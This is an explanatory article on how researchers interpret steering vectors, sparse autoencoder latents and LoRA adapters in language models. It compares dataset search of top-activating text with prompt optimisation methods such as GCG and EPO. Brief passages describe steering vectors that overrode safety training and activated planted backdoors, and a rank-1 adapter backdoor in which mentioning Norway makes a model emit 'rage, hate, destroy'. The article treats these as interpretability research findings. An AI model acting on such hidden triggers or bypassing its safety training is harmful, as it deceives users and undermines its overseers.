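# Interpreting steering vectors and circuit components in language models without exhaustive dataset search

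## What steering vectors and circuit components are

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them layer by layer to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs to change what it writes, for example to make its prose more formal or to make it refuse less often. A circuit component is a part of the model involved in a computation, such as a neuron, an attention head or a group of these. Researchers often have a steering vector or circuit component without knowing what it represents. To find out, they usually run a large body of text through the model and read the passages that activate it most. This is a lot of work for a handful of vectors, and it can reveal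 only what the text contains. The alternatives all rely on a few facts about how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, stores and passes on information.

### The residual stream and the parts that use it

At each token position a transformer carries one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two updates in layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

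$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The residual stream vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can study each component's contribution separately, or steer the model by adding another vector to the sum.

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. A head computes a query vector from the current position and compares it with key vectors from the positions it can attend to. It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream.

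The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time:

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each neuron has one row of $W_1$ and one column of $W_2$. It takes the dot product of its row with the stream, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. It then multiplies its column by the result and adds the product to the stream. So even a single neuron has two vectors, one for comparing with the stream and one for adding to it, and they need not be similar.

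A circuit is a set of these components and the connections that carry information between them. A well-known example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads together let a model continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt.

### Directions, and what it means to match one

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them harder to interpret. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model encodes more features than its activations have dimensions. It therefore has to store the features along directions that are only nearly at right angles, and each neuron is involved in representing many features. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis, since such neurons can also arise in other ways.

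Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning vectors in activation space, ignoring their length. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to such a direction. It claims both that adding the direction to a model's activations changes the model's behaviour accordingly, and that how far an activation extends along the direction shows how strongly the concept is present. Good examples support both claims, but some concepts spread over several interacting dimensions, so the survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law.

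The dot product of two vectors, a and b, measures how well they match. It multiplies them entry by entry and sums the results. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing it by only the length of b gives the projection of a onto b, which is how far a extends in the direction of b.

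Suppose a residual stream has only two entries, and some text produces the activation $h = (3, 4)$, of length 5. Its dot product with the vector $v = (2, 0)$, of length 2, is $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 0 = 6$. The projection of $h$ onto $v$ is 3, and the cosine is $6 / (5 \times 2) = 0.6$. Another text produces $k = (5, 12)$, of length 13. Its dot product with $v$ is higher, at 10, but its cosine is lower, at $10 / (13 \times 2)$, or about 0.38. The second text therefore matches $v$ better by dot product and the first matches better by cosine, because the dot product grows with the length of the activation.

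Adding $v$ to $h$ changes the stream to $(5, 4)$, and the effect on the model's output depends on later components. Suppose a neuron in a later layer has input weights $(1, -1)$ and no bias. Before the addition, its input was $3 - 4 = -1$, which ReLU turned into zero. Now its input is $5 - 4 = 1$, so it adds its output vector to the stream, which in this example makes French words more likely. Another neuron with input weights $(0, 1)$ gets 4 both times, so its output does not change. Doubling $v$ to $(4, 0)$ would make the first neuron's activation three times as large, but the cosine between $v$ and $h$ would stay at 0.6, and that cosine gives no information about the effect on French words.

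### Read directions and write directions

A read direction is a vector that is compared with activations, while a write direction is added to them. We can therefore interpret a read direction by finding the inputs that match it, but for a write direction we need to look at what it changes downstream. In practice, these two methods can give different answers for the same vector.

A steering vector is built to induce a behaviour, but people also use the same vector to detect it. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) computes one vector for each of 20 behaviours in models' written reasoning and offers the vectors for both uses. Directions built for detection are also used for steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the linear probe among the steering methods it compares. A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell activations that express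 a concept from activations that do not. Its weights are therefore a read direction, and the method steers the model by adding them to the residual stream.

### How researchers make steering vectors

The commonest recipe subtracts. In its simplest form, Activation Addition, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises it, a researcher runs two contrasting prompts through the model, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and adds the difference at one token position during generation. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, take $n$ multiple-choice questions and compute

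$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} \right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the chosen layer's activation at the answer letter when question $i$ ends with the answer that shows the behaviour, and $h_i^{-}$ is the corresponding activation for the answer that does not. The letter that goes with the behaviour varies randomly across questions, so the difference between "A" and "B" averages out.

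The texts need not come in pairs. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) builds vectors for 334 concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. Each vector $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ is the mean activation over 48 texts that express the concept minus the mean over 48 that do not. Such vectors have some meaning as read directions by construction, because the average dot product with $v$ is higher for the positive texts than for the negative ones by exactly $v \cdot v$, the squared length of $v$. This is guaranteed only for the texts used to build the vector, and it holds whatever the reason for the difference between the two sets.

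Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* that an activation on an answer letter may not represent the behaviour. In their example, the question is whether to secretly keep some buried gold. They appended the answer in favour of keeping it, added a CAA vector for wealth-seeking, and let Llama-2-7b-chat continue, but the continuation recommended honesty. This is only one example, but it shows how a model can process an answer without being disposed to act on it.

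Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains the vector on its effects. The data are questions $q$, each with a full response $r_T$ that shows the target behaviour and a response $r_O$ that shows the opposite. The vector starts at zero. At each step the procedure draws a batch of examples and a random sign $d$, either 1 or −1, adds $dv$ to the activations $A_L(q)$ at layer $L$, and adjusts $v$ to reduce the loss

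$$-\log \sigma\!\left( d\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_T \mid A_L(q) + dv)}{\pi(r_T \mid A_L(q))} - d\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_O \mid A_L(q) + dv)}{\pi(r_O \mid A_L(q))} \right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the rest of the model gives to a response, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may drift from the original. Each fraction compares the steered model with the unsteered one. When $d$ is 1, the loss falls as adding $v$ makes the target response more likely and the opposite response less likely. When $d$ is −1, the loss falls as subtracting $v$ does the reverse. The model's weights stay fixed during training.

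This loss does not involve matching, so a BiPO vector can steer a model well even if no text produces an activation that points along it. Each vector is also specific to a layer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which used BiPO to make Llama models more or less relationship-seeking, tested a range of layers and found the middle ones most effective.

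Researchers can find some steering vectors without first describing a behaviour. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduces a method that trains a vector at an early layer to change the activations in later layers as much as possible, sometimes using a single prompt. Some of the vectors it found overrode safety training, and some activated planted backdoors (behaviours that a model has learned to show only after a secret trigger). The researcher chooses the prompt and the layer, then learns what the vector does by observing the steered model's behaviour.

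### Sparse autoencoder latents and rank-1 adapters

Two other sources supply directions in bulk, and both keep reading and writing apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Mayne and colleagues,

$$f(a) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

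where $\sigma$ is now an activation function such as ReLU, $a$ is the activation and $\hat{a}$ the reconstruction. The list $f$ is much longer than $a$, and training pushes most of its entries to zero. Each entry is a latent. Its row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, the encoder direction, is a read direction and determines when the latent fires. Its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the decoder direction, is the write direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction, and researchers also use it as a steering vector.

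De Schamphelaere and colleagues spell out how a latent's activation depends on the cosine. With encoder direction $w$, bias $b$ and residual stream $h$, it is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left( \cos(w, h)\, \|w\|\, \|h\| + b \right)$$

so a text can make the latent fire by pointing the stream the right way or, if the cosine is positive, by making it longer. One of the SAEs they use has about 131,000 latents. Nobody chose these in advance, whereas the maker of a steering vector usually picks a target behaviour first, a contrast that *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) draws for the features it extracts from Claude 3 Sonnet. An obvious idea is to pass a steering vector through the encoder and read off which latents light up, but Mayne and colleagues found that this gives misleading answers.

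Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way of fine-tuning a model. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) gives the general form:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

where $r$ is the rank of the correction and $\alpha$ a scaling constant. At rank 1, $A$ shrinks to a single row $a$ and $B$ to a single column $b$, so for an input $x$ the adapter adds $\alpha\,(a \cdot x)\, b$. The vector $a$ is the read direction: its dot product with the input sets how strongly the adapter acts. The vector $b$ is what the adapter writes. Where $b$ lands inside an MLP rather than in the residual stream, multiplying it by the MLP's output matrix gives the corresponding direction in the stream, at least roughly.

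The two vectors can have completely different meanings. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters as backdoors, and in one of them a mention of Norway makes the model produce the words "rage, hate, destroy". In that adapter, $a$ has to detect the mention of Norway and $b$ has to produce the rage. Replacing $a$ and $b$ with $-a$ and $-b$ leaves the adapter unchanged, so neither vector has a correct sign by itself, and interpreting either one requires trying both signs.

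Adapters of this sort can produce many unlabelled directions. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put one on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and trained the adapters on 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. The adapters recovered 73 to 90 per cent of what full fine-tuning gained on three reasoning benchmarks. They also produced 448 read values at each token. Using the top-activating text, a language model classified 22 per cent of these values as having a single clear meaning, about the same rate as for ordinary neurons.

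### Why the maker of a vector may not know its meaning

Even a steering vector built for a specific purpose needs interpreting, because subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of text, including unintended ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common unintended differences.

The unintended difference can outweigh the intended one. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector meant to capture sound reasoning, built by contrasting a model's successes and failures at labeling pairs of sentences as "entailment" or "contradiction". On the contradiction items, however, nearly all the successes were outputs of "contradiction" and nearly all the failures were outputs of "entailment", so the vector amounted to a preference for one label over the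 other. The same will happen in any two-way classification task where a model's errors fall mostly on one class.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced such a fault to measure its effect. For each of ten AxBench concepts, they built a balanced training set and another of equal size in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one cluster of topics. They then computed a vector by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from the target concept's mean. With the skewed data, this vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the overrepresented topic, and its steering score was 0.306, down from 0.565 with the balanced data, on a scale that runs to 2. The skew was deliberately extreme, so these figures describe a severe case rather than a typical one. Still, someone who knew only the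 concept's name would have badly misdescribed that vector.

The effect a steering vector is trained to produce evidently does not determine its direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies models that learn what a codename stands for, for instance that "City 12345" is London. The obvious steering vector is the activation for London minus the activation for the codename, and it works well at early layers. But the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it, and vectors trained with different random seeds had low cosine similarity with one another.

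Some vectors come with no data to consult, such as SAE latents, directions found without labels, and adapters that someone else trained and released. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) finds directions of writing style in a model's activations without labels, then uses a second language model to name them. Because such names can sound right without being faithful to the model, it also has human raters evaluate the names.

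## Searching a dataset for top-activating text, and what it costs

A researcher can search a large collection of text (a corpus) for passages that match a vector, even when nobody knows how the vector came about. This search treats the vector as a read direction, so it gives only indirect evidence of what a steering vector does when added to the model.

### How the search works

The researcher splits the corpus into short passages of equal length, called windows, and runs each one through the subject model (the model under study). For a neuron or SAE latent, each token's score is the activation on that token. For a steering vector, the score is usually the dot product or cosine similarity between the vector and the residual stream at a chosen layer. A window's score is its highest token score. The program keeps only the highest-scoring windows, and a person or a language model reads them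 and describes what they have in common.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 for this last step. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 read passages along with the neuron's activations and wrote a short description. It then predicted the activations from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8.

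*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests the same descriptions more strictly, by checking whether a neuron fires on all the texts that refer to the described concept and no others, and whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the descriptions given with the most confidence had high error rates, and intervening on their neurons had little or no such effect.

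Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper pipeline for SAE latents and released it as Delphi. They ran 10 million tokens through the subject model in windows of 256 and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, Llama 3.1 70B received 40 examples of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and wrote a description. Another model call then tested the description by one of several methods. In detection, the model reads the description and decides which passages activate the latent. Some of the passages don't activate it, so a description that fits almost any text scores badly. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

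Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the top examples were concise and specific but missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on examples from the whole activation range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful. With a steering vector, the researcher also has to decide how high a dot product counts as a match, because the vector has a nonzero dot product with nearly every token, whereas an SAE latent is zero on most tokens.

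For someone with only a few vectors, the main expense is scanning the dataset, since writing the descriptions costs little. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, estimated in July 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents, or about 9 cents each, and nine-tenths of that went to scoring.

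### What a scan costs

Running the model takes nearly all the compute in a scan. By the usual estimate of two arithmetic operations per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs roughly 54 billion operations per token. If its residual stream has 5,120 entries, comparing it with one direction takes only about 10,000 more. Scanning for a thousand directions therefore takes hardly more compute than scanning for one, provided the researcher has all of them at the start.

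Methods that search for an activating prompt need a separate run for each direction. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) points out that they use much less compute than a dataset scan for a few directions, while a scan spreads its fixed compute across thousands. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) argues that scanning takes too much compute to be practical for circuits and collections of latents.

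We can check these claims against timings from De Schamphelaere and colleagues, who ran Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the size in the example above, on an H200 data-centre GPU. Scanning 10 million tokens for 512 directions took 6.3 seconds per direction, or about 3,200 seconds (54 minutes) in total. They also ran two prompt-search algorithms, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which start from random tokens and improve them by swapping one at a time. GCG took 274.5 seconds per direction and EPO took 932, so the whole scan took as long as about 12 GCG runs or 3.5 EPO runs. For all 512 directions, GCG would have taken 39 hours and EPO 133.

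Overlapping windows accounted for much of the scan's running time. Each 64-token window started 16 tokens after the one before, so the model processed most tokens four times. The windows overlap so that a token at the start of one, where it has no earlier text for context, also appears further along in another. Without the overlap, the scan would have taken about 14 minutes, slightly less than a single EPO run. Longer windows, such as Delphi's 256-token windows, also give most tokens some context, without processing them repeatedly.

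Some searches use far more text. Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile, a public training corpus, for their neuron examples. The table below scales the H200 timings up to that size, assuming running time grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed. Only the first row comes directly from measurements.

| Scan of a 27-billion-parameter model | H200 time | GCG runs at the same cost | EPO runs at the same cost |
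|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens, overlapping windows | 54 minutes | 12 | 3.5 |
| 10 million tokens, no overlap | 14 minutes | 3 | 0.9 |
| 500 million tokens, overlapping windows | 45 hours | 590 | 170 |
| 500 million tokens, no overlap | 12 hours | 150 | 45 |

These break-even points depend on the settings. Thompson and colleagues report about 200 seconds for an EPO run on Pythia-12B with an RTX A6000, an older workstation GPU, and Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per run on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. Scanning a dataset with a smaller model would also take less compute. The break-even points compare only compute, and the methods also differ in how closely their results match a direction. On 64 of the directions that De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested, the best corpus passage was a closer match than GCG's prompt for 80 per cent and a closer match than EPO's for 88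 per cent. Those directions were activations from ordinary web text, which gives a search through web text an advantage.

### Saving activations for later searches

A scan that keeps only the top windows can't be reused for a direction found later. A researcher who expects to test more directions can save the activations instead. Ten million activations from one layer, each with 5,120 two-byte entries, take up about 102 GB. Scoring a new direction then requires only a dot product with each saved activation, and all of these together take about as much arithmetic as running the 27-billion-parameter model on two tokens. Reading the file takes longer than the arithmetic, about half a minute from a drive that reads 3 GB per second.

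Other quantities can also be computed from the saved activations, such as the SAE latents at that layer or the sum of several latents. A researcher who later thinks of a group of latents in that layer therefore does not need a new scan. Saved activations do not help with a different layer, the attention pattern inside a head, or a fine-tuned copy of the model. Saving more of them soon becomes impractical. Saving 20 layers would take about 2 TB, and saving a single layer for 500 million tokens would take about 5 TB.

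For SAE latents, someone else may already have done the search. Cardoso and colleagues got dataset examples for Gemma 2 2B from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores them. Neuronpedia will not have examples for a new steering vector.

Dataset search takes a prohibitive amount of compute only in some cases. Searching 10 million tokens for one vector takes less than an hour on one GPU, even with a fairly large model and overlapping windows. Compute becomes a serious obstacle when the relevant text is so rare that finding it takes hundreds of millions of tokens, and the scan covers only a few directions. The time also adds up when a researcher studies a circuit across several layers and keeps changing the objective in response to the last result. Twenty rounds of the 54-minute scan would take 18 hours, whereas twenty objectives chosen in advance could share one scan.

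### Rare text and concepts that occur together

Paulo and colleagues measured how many latents never fire on a sample of text, using an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. In 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, cut into 256-token windows, 15 per cent of the latents never fired. Lengthening the windows to 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the SAE, reduced this to 5 per cent without a bigger corpus. Keeping the 256-token windows but using the same amount of text from the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, reduced it to 1 per cent.

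Some triggers are rare in any ordinary text. If a phrase appears at random once per 100 million tokens on average, a 10-million-token scan has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. A 500-million-token scan has a more than 99 per cent chance, but it would typically find only about five occurrences, which may not be enough to tell what the passages have in common.

Thompson and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Using EPO, they found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and responds more strongly to "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone. They consider some of these prompts almost impossible to find in training data. The misspelling is useful to know about because people make such typos. The value of the stranger combinations is less clear, because a prompt that hardly anyone would write may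 reveal little about the neuron's usual role.

Common text causes a different problem when two concepts nearly always occur together. Cardoso and colleagues mention a topic correlated with the language of the text. If almost all the recipes in a corpus are in French, a direction for cooking and a direction for French could have much the same top passages. English recipes and French news reports would distinguish the two directions, but a researcher has to suspect the confusion before adding such texts.

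### Passages that match only weakly

A search always returns a list, even if nothing in the corpus matches the direction well. De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured how close the best match was for 486 activations taken from web documents. They first subtracted the average activation from both vectors, because residual stream activations share a large component that would otherwise distort the cosine. The best match had an average cosine of 0.497 in 1.25 million tokens and 0.572 in 10 million, a gain of 0.0251 per doubling. If the same gain continued, which they do not claim, reaching an average of about 0.71 would require searching 500 million tokens, 50 times as many.

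At a cosine of 0.572, only about a third of the activation's squared length lies along the target direction ($0.572^2 \approx 0.33$), and the rest is at right angles to it. The passage may therefore be mostly about something else and match the direction only incidentally. The same researchers also trained a language model to write activating text, and a single text from it matched these targets more closely, with an average cosine of 0.759.

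Some directions have no simple pattern in the text that activates them, however well that text matches the direction. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation. It activates on passages where such words are likely to come next, and these passages vary too much for a simple description. The latent's effect on the output is much easier to describe. Searching for the meaning of a steering vector may involve the same problem, since people usually choose these vectors for their effects.

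### When different corpora suggest different meanings

Even a list with a clear theme can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, an older language model that researchers often use to turn a sentence into a single vector, on about 625,000 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. Among the Quora questions, the ones that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with dates and described past events. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who searched only one of these three corpora would have found a convincing explanation of the neuron, but the explanation would have depended on which corpus they chose.

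To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw, without knowing whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or randomly chosen sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

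The result for random directions matters most for steering vectors. The top sentences for these directions had a theme as often as those for real neurons, so a coherent list is weak evidence that a direction represents a concept. Random vectors make a useful control, and adding a few to a scan takes almost no extra compute.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. The four corpora occupy different regions of its activation space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore often have something in common, whether or not the direction represents it. The annotators were another source of error. One found patterns in 56 per cent of the directions, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

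Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as each neuron's activation increased. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four corpora, though chance alone would have produced almost none. The study covers only a few dozen directions in one older model and uses whole-sentence vectors, so the rates may differ for token activations in current models.

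The researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly does this for neurons that predict a particular next token. Each set of top passages came from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that a neuron might still be most active in only one kind of text, such as ordinary prose, in which case all its top passages could be of that kind.

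When a search covers several corpora but keeps only one combined list, some corpora can be left out of the results. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten scores from pairs of corpora and found that the two ranges overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one corpus scored higher than every top sentence from the other, so a combined top ten would have included only one corpus. Keeping a separate list for each corpus avoids this without extra model runs.

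## Optimising a prompt to activate a direction

A researcher can construct text that matches a vector instead of searching a corpus for it. They start from a random input, measure how strongly it activates the vector, and repeatedly change it to raise the activation. Researchers developed this method, called feature visualisation, for image models, and it proved much harder to apply to text.

### Feature visualisation in image models

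An image is a grid of numbers, so the gradient (the rate at which a neuron's activation changes with each of those numbers) shows how to adjust every pixel to raise the activation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise, adjusts each pixel slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The result is a picture of something the neuron responds to.

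Optimising an image from noise helps separate concepts that nearly always occur together in a dataset, because the image contains only what the optimisation has added.

Without constraints, the optimisation produces noisy patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't look like anything recognisable. Researchers therefore constrain the image, for example by penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels, or by shifting and rotating the image slightly at each step to remove patterns that only work in one exact position. Olah and colleagues note that stronger constraints give more realistic images but bring back misleading correlations. Allowing only real photographs is the strictest constraint, and is equivalent to dataset search.

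### Why text is harder

A pixel can change gradually from green to red. There is no such path between the words "green" and "red", as Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) note in *What does BERT dream of?*

A language model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, whose entries can change gradually. One could therefore optimise the embeddings and then replace each with the nearest real word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, using a small model trained on image captions. The optimised vectors ended up far from any real word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest one. After the replacement, the activations were too low to match those of phrases from a corpus.

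The Gumbel-softmax trick worked better. It lets each position hold a weighted mixture of words and gradually forces nearly all the weight onto one of them. In a test on 160 neurons, it outperformed corpus search. For one neuron, the best phrase in the corpus was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4, while optimisation found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which reached 64.5.

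The same method often failed on BERT, even though Bäuerle and Wexler started from sentences that already ranked among the top ten in a corpus. To find out why, they let only one word change and compared the result with every word in the vocabulary. In one case the best word was "hands", but the optimisation had given it a very low weight and ended with a choice among three word fragments that did not activate the neuron much. In another case the neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to words with similar embeddings, so moving gradually towards "for" would have produced little increase in activation along the way.

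### Estimating the effect of a token swap

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) avoids mixtures and runs the model only on real tokens. It uses the gradient to decide which tokens to try.

To obtain that gradient, GCG represents the token at position $i$ as a one-hot vector $x_i$. This has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $x_i$ by the embedding matrix $E$ selects that token's row, just as looking it up would. Unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient, so one backward pass through the model gives a number for every token at every position, including the tokens not in the prompt. If $f$ is the activation, the estimated change from replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ is

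$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,a}} = (E_b - E_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two tokens' embeddings and $\nabla_{e_i} f$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced this estimate for swapping single characters. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used it to shortlist the $k$ most promising tokens for a position, then ran the model on each of them to get its exact score.

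With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 possible single-token swaps. Testing them would take one forward pass each, while estimating all their effects takes one forward and one backward pass in total.

The estimate assumes that the activation changes at a constant rate. This is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. Suppose the activation depends on a two-entry embedding $(p, q)$ as $p^2 + q$, and the current token's embedding is $(1, 0)$. The activation is 1 and the gradient is $(2, 1)$. For a token with embedding $(2, 1)$, the estimated change is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 3$ and the true change is 4. For a token with embedding $(-3, 0)$, the estimated change is $2 \times (-4) = -8$ but the true change is $+8$, so the estimate ranks the better swap below the worse one.

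GCG allows for such errors by testing many swaps. As Cardoso and colleagues describe it, each step computes the gradient for the current prompt, then creates a batch of new prompts by replacing a token with one drawn at random from the $k$ tokens with the best estimates. The algorithm runs the model on the whole batch and keeps the prompt with the best exact score for the next step. The procedure does not favour readable text, a limitation that *ContextBench* (2025) also notes, so the result is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

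### Balancing activation against fluency

Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) in January 2024 to find prompts that are both strongly activating and readable. They measure readability by how well a language model $m$ predicts each token from the ones before it. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \left( -\log m(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\le i}) \right)$$

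The sum divided by $n$ is the mean cross-entropy, which is low for fluent text. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 40 would have a cross-entropy of about 3.7, which is also the average for 12-token stretches of the Pile. The researchers treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as plausible text, since about 98 per cent of ordinary text would fall below that if the scores were normally distributed. The model that measures fluency can differ from the subject model if both split text into the same tokens, and larger models produced prompts that people found easier to understand.

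The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation to give up for fluency. The best value varies between neurons or directions and isn't known in advance, so EPO tries eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. The table below illustrates this trade-off with three prompts that EPO found for a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, an open language model. The scores are calculated from the activations and fluency figures that Thompson and colleagues report.

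| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting | −0.05 | 3.75 | −37.5 | −3.8 | −0.4 |
| HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In | 4.71 | 6.31 | −58.4 | −1.6 | 4.1 |
| OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 6.71 | 11.96 | −112.9 | −5.3 | 5.5 |

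The most readable prompt scores highest at $\lambda = 10$, and the most activating one scores highest at $\lambda = 0.1$. No prompt in the table beats another on both activation and fluency. The Pareto frontier is the set of prompts that no other prompt found in the search beats on both. EPO returns this whole set, and the researcher then decides how much garbling to tolerate.

In the Pythia experiments, a run starts with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, one for each value of $\lambda$. EPO uses GCG's method to make 32 variants of each prompt, replacing one token in each variant with one of the 512 tokens estimated to be best. It scores all 256 variants at each of the eight values and keeps the best variant for each value. The same variant can be kept for more than one value, and a version that prevented this performed much worse. With a single prompt and $\lambda$ set to zero, EPO is the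 same as GCG.

The search can get stuck on a prompt that no single swap improves, so EPO restarts every 30 rounds. It picks a random value of $\lambda$ between 0.667 and 6 and keeps only the prompt that scores best at that value. The frontier gets worse at first, but within ten rounds it is usually better than before at every level of fluency. A full run has 300 rounds and tests about 77,000 prompts.

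### The "example" neuron

The most detailed case in the Pythia experiments is neuron 5 in layer 10 (L10.N5), which responds to phrases that introduce an example. Prompts optimised with EPO showed that it responds not only to the misspelling "exmaple" described earlier but also to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to other misspellings, such as "Exsample" and "For exampl,". A fairly fluent prompt ending in "so for example" reached an activation of 7.3, with a cross-entropy of 3.5. The strongest prompt, a garbled string ending in "example,", reached 10.2, with a cross-entropy of 8.2.

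Thompson and colleagues suggest that several parts of the model detect different phrases and that their effects on the neuron add up, because combinations such as "ie example, if" and "for EX'd example" activate it strongly. The prompts they list only partly support this. Those combinations reached activations of 6.7 and 8.9, but the two strongest prompts both end in ordinary phrases. The rest of the text also differs from prompt to prompt, so we cannot tell from the listed activations how much each phrase contributes.

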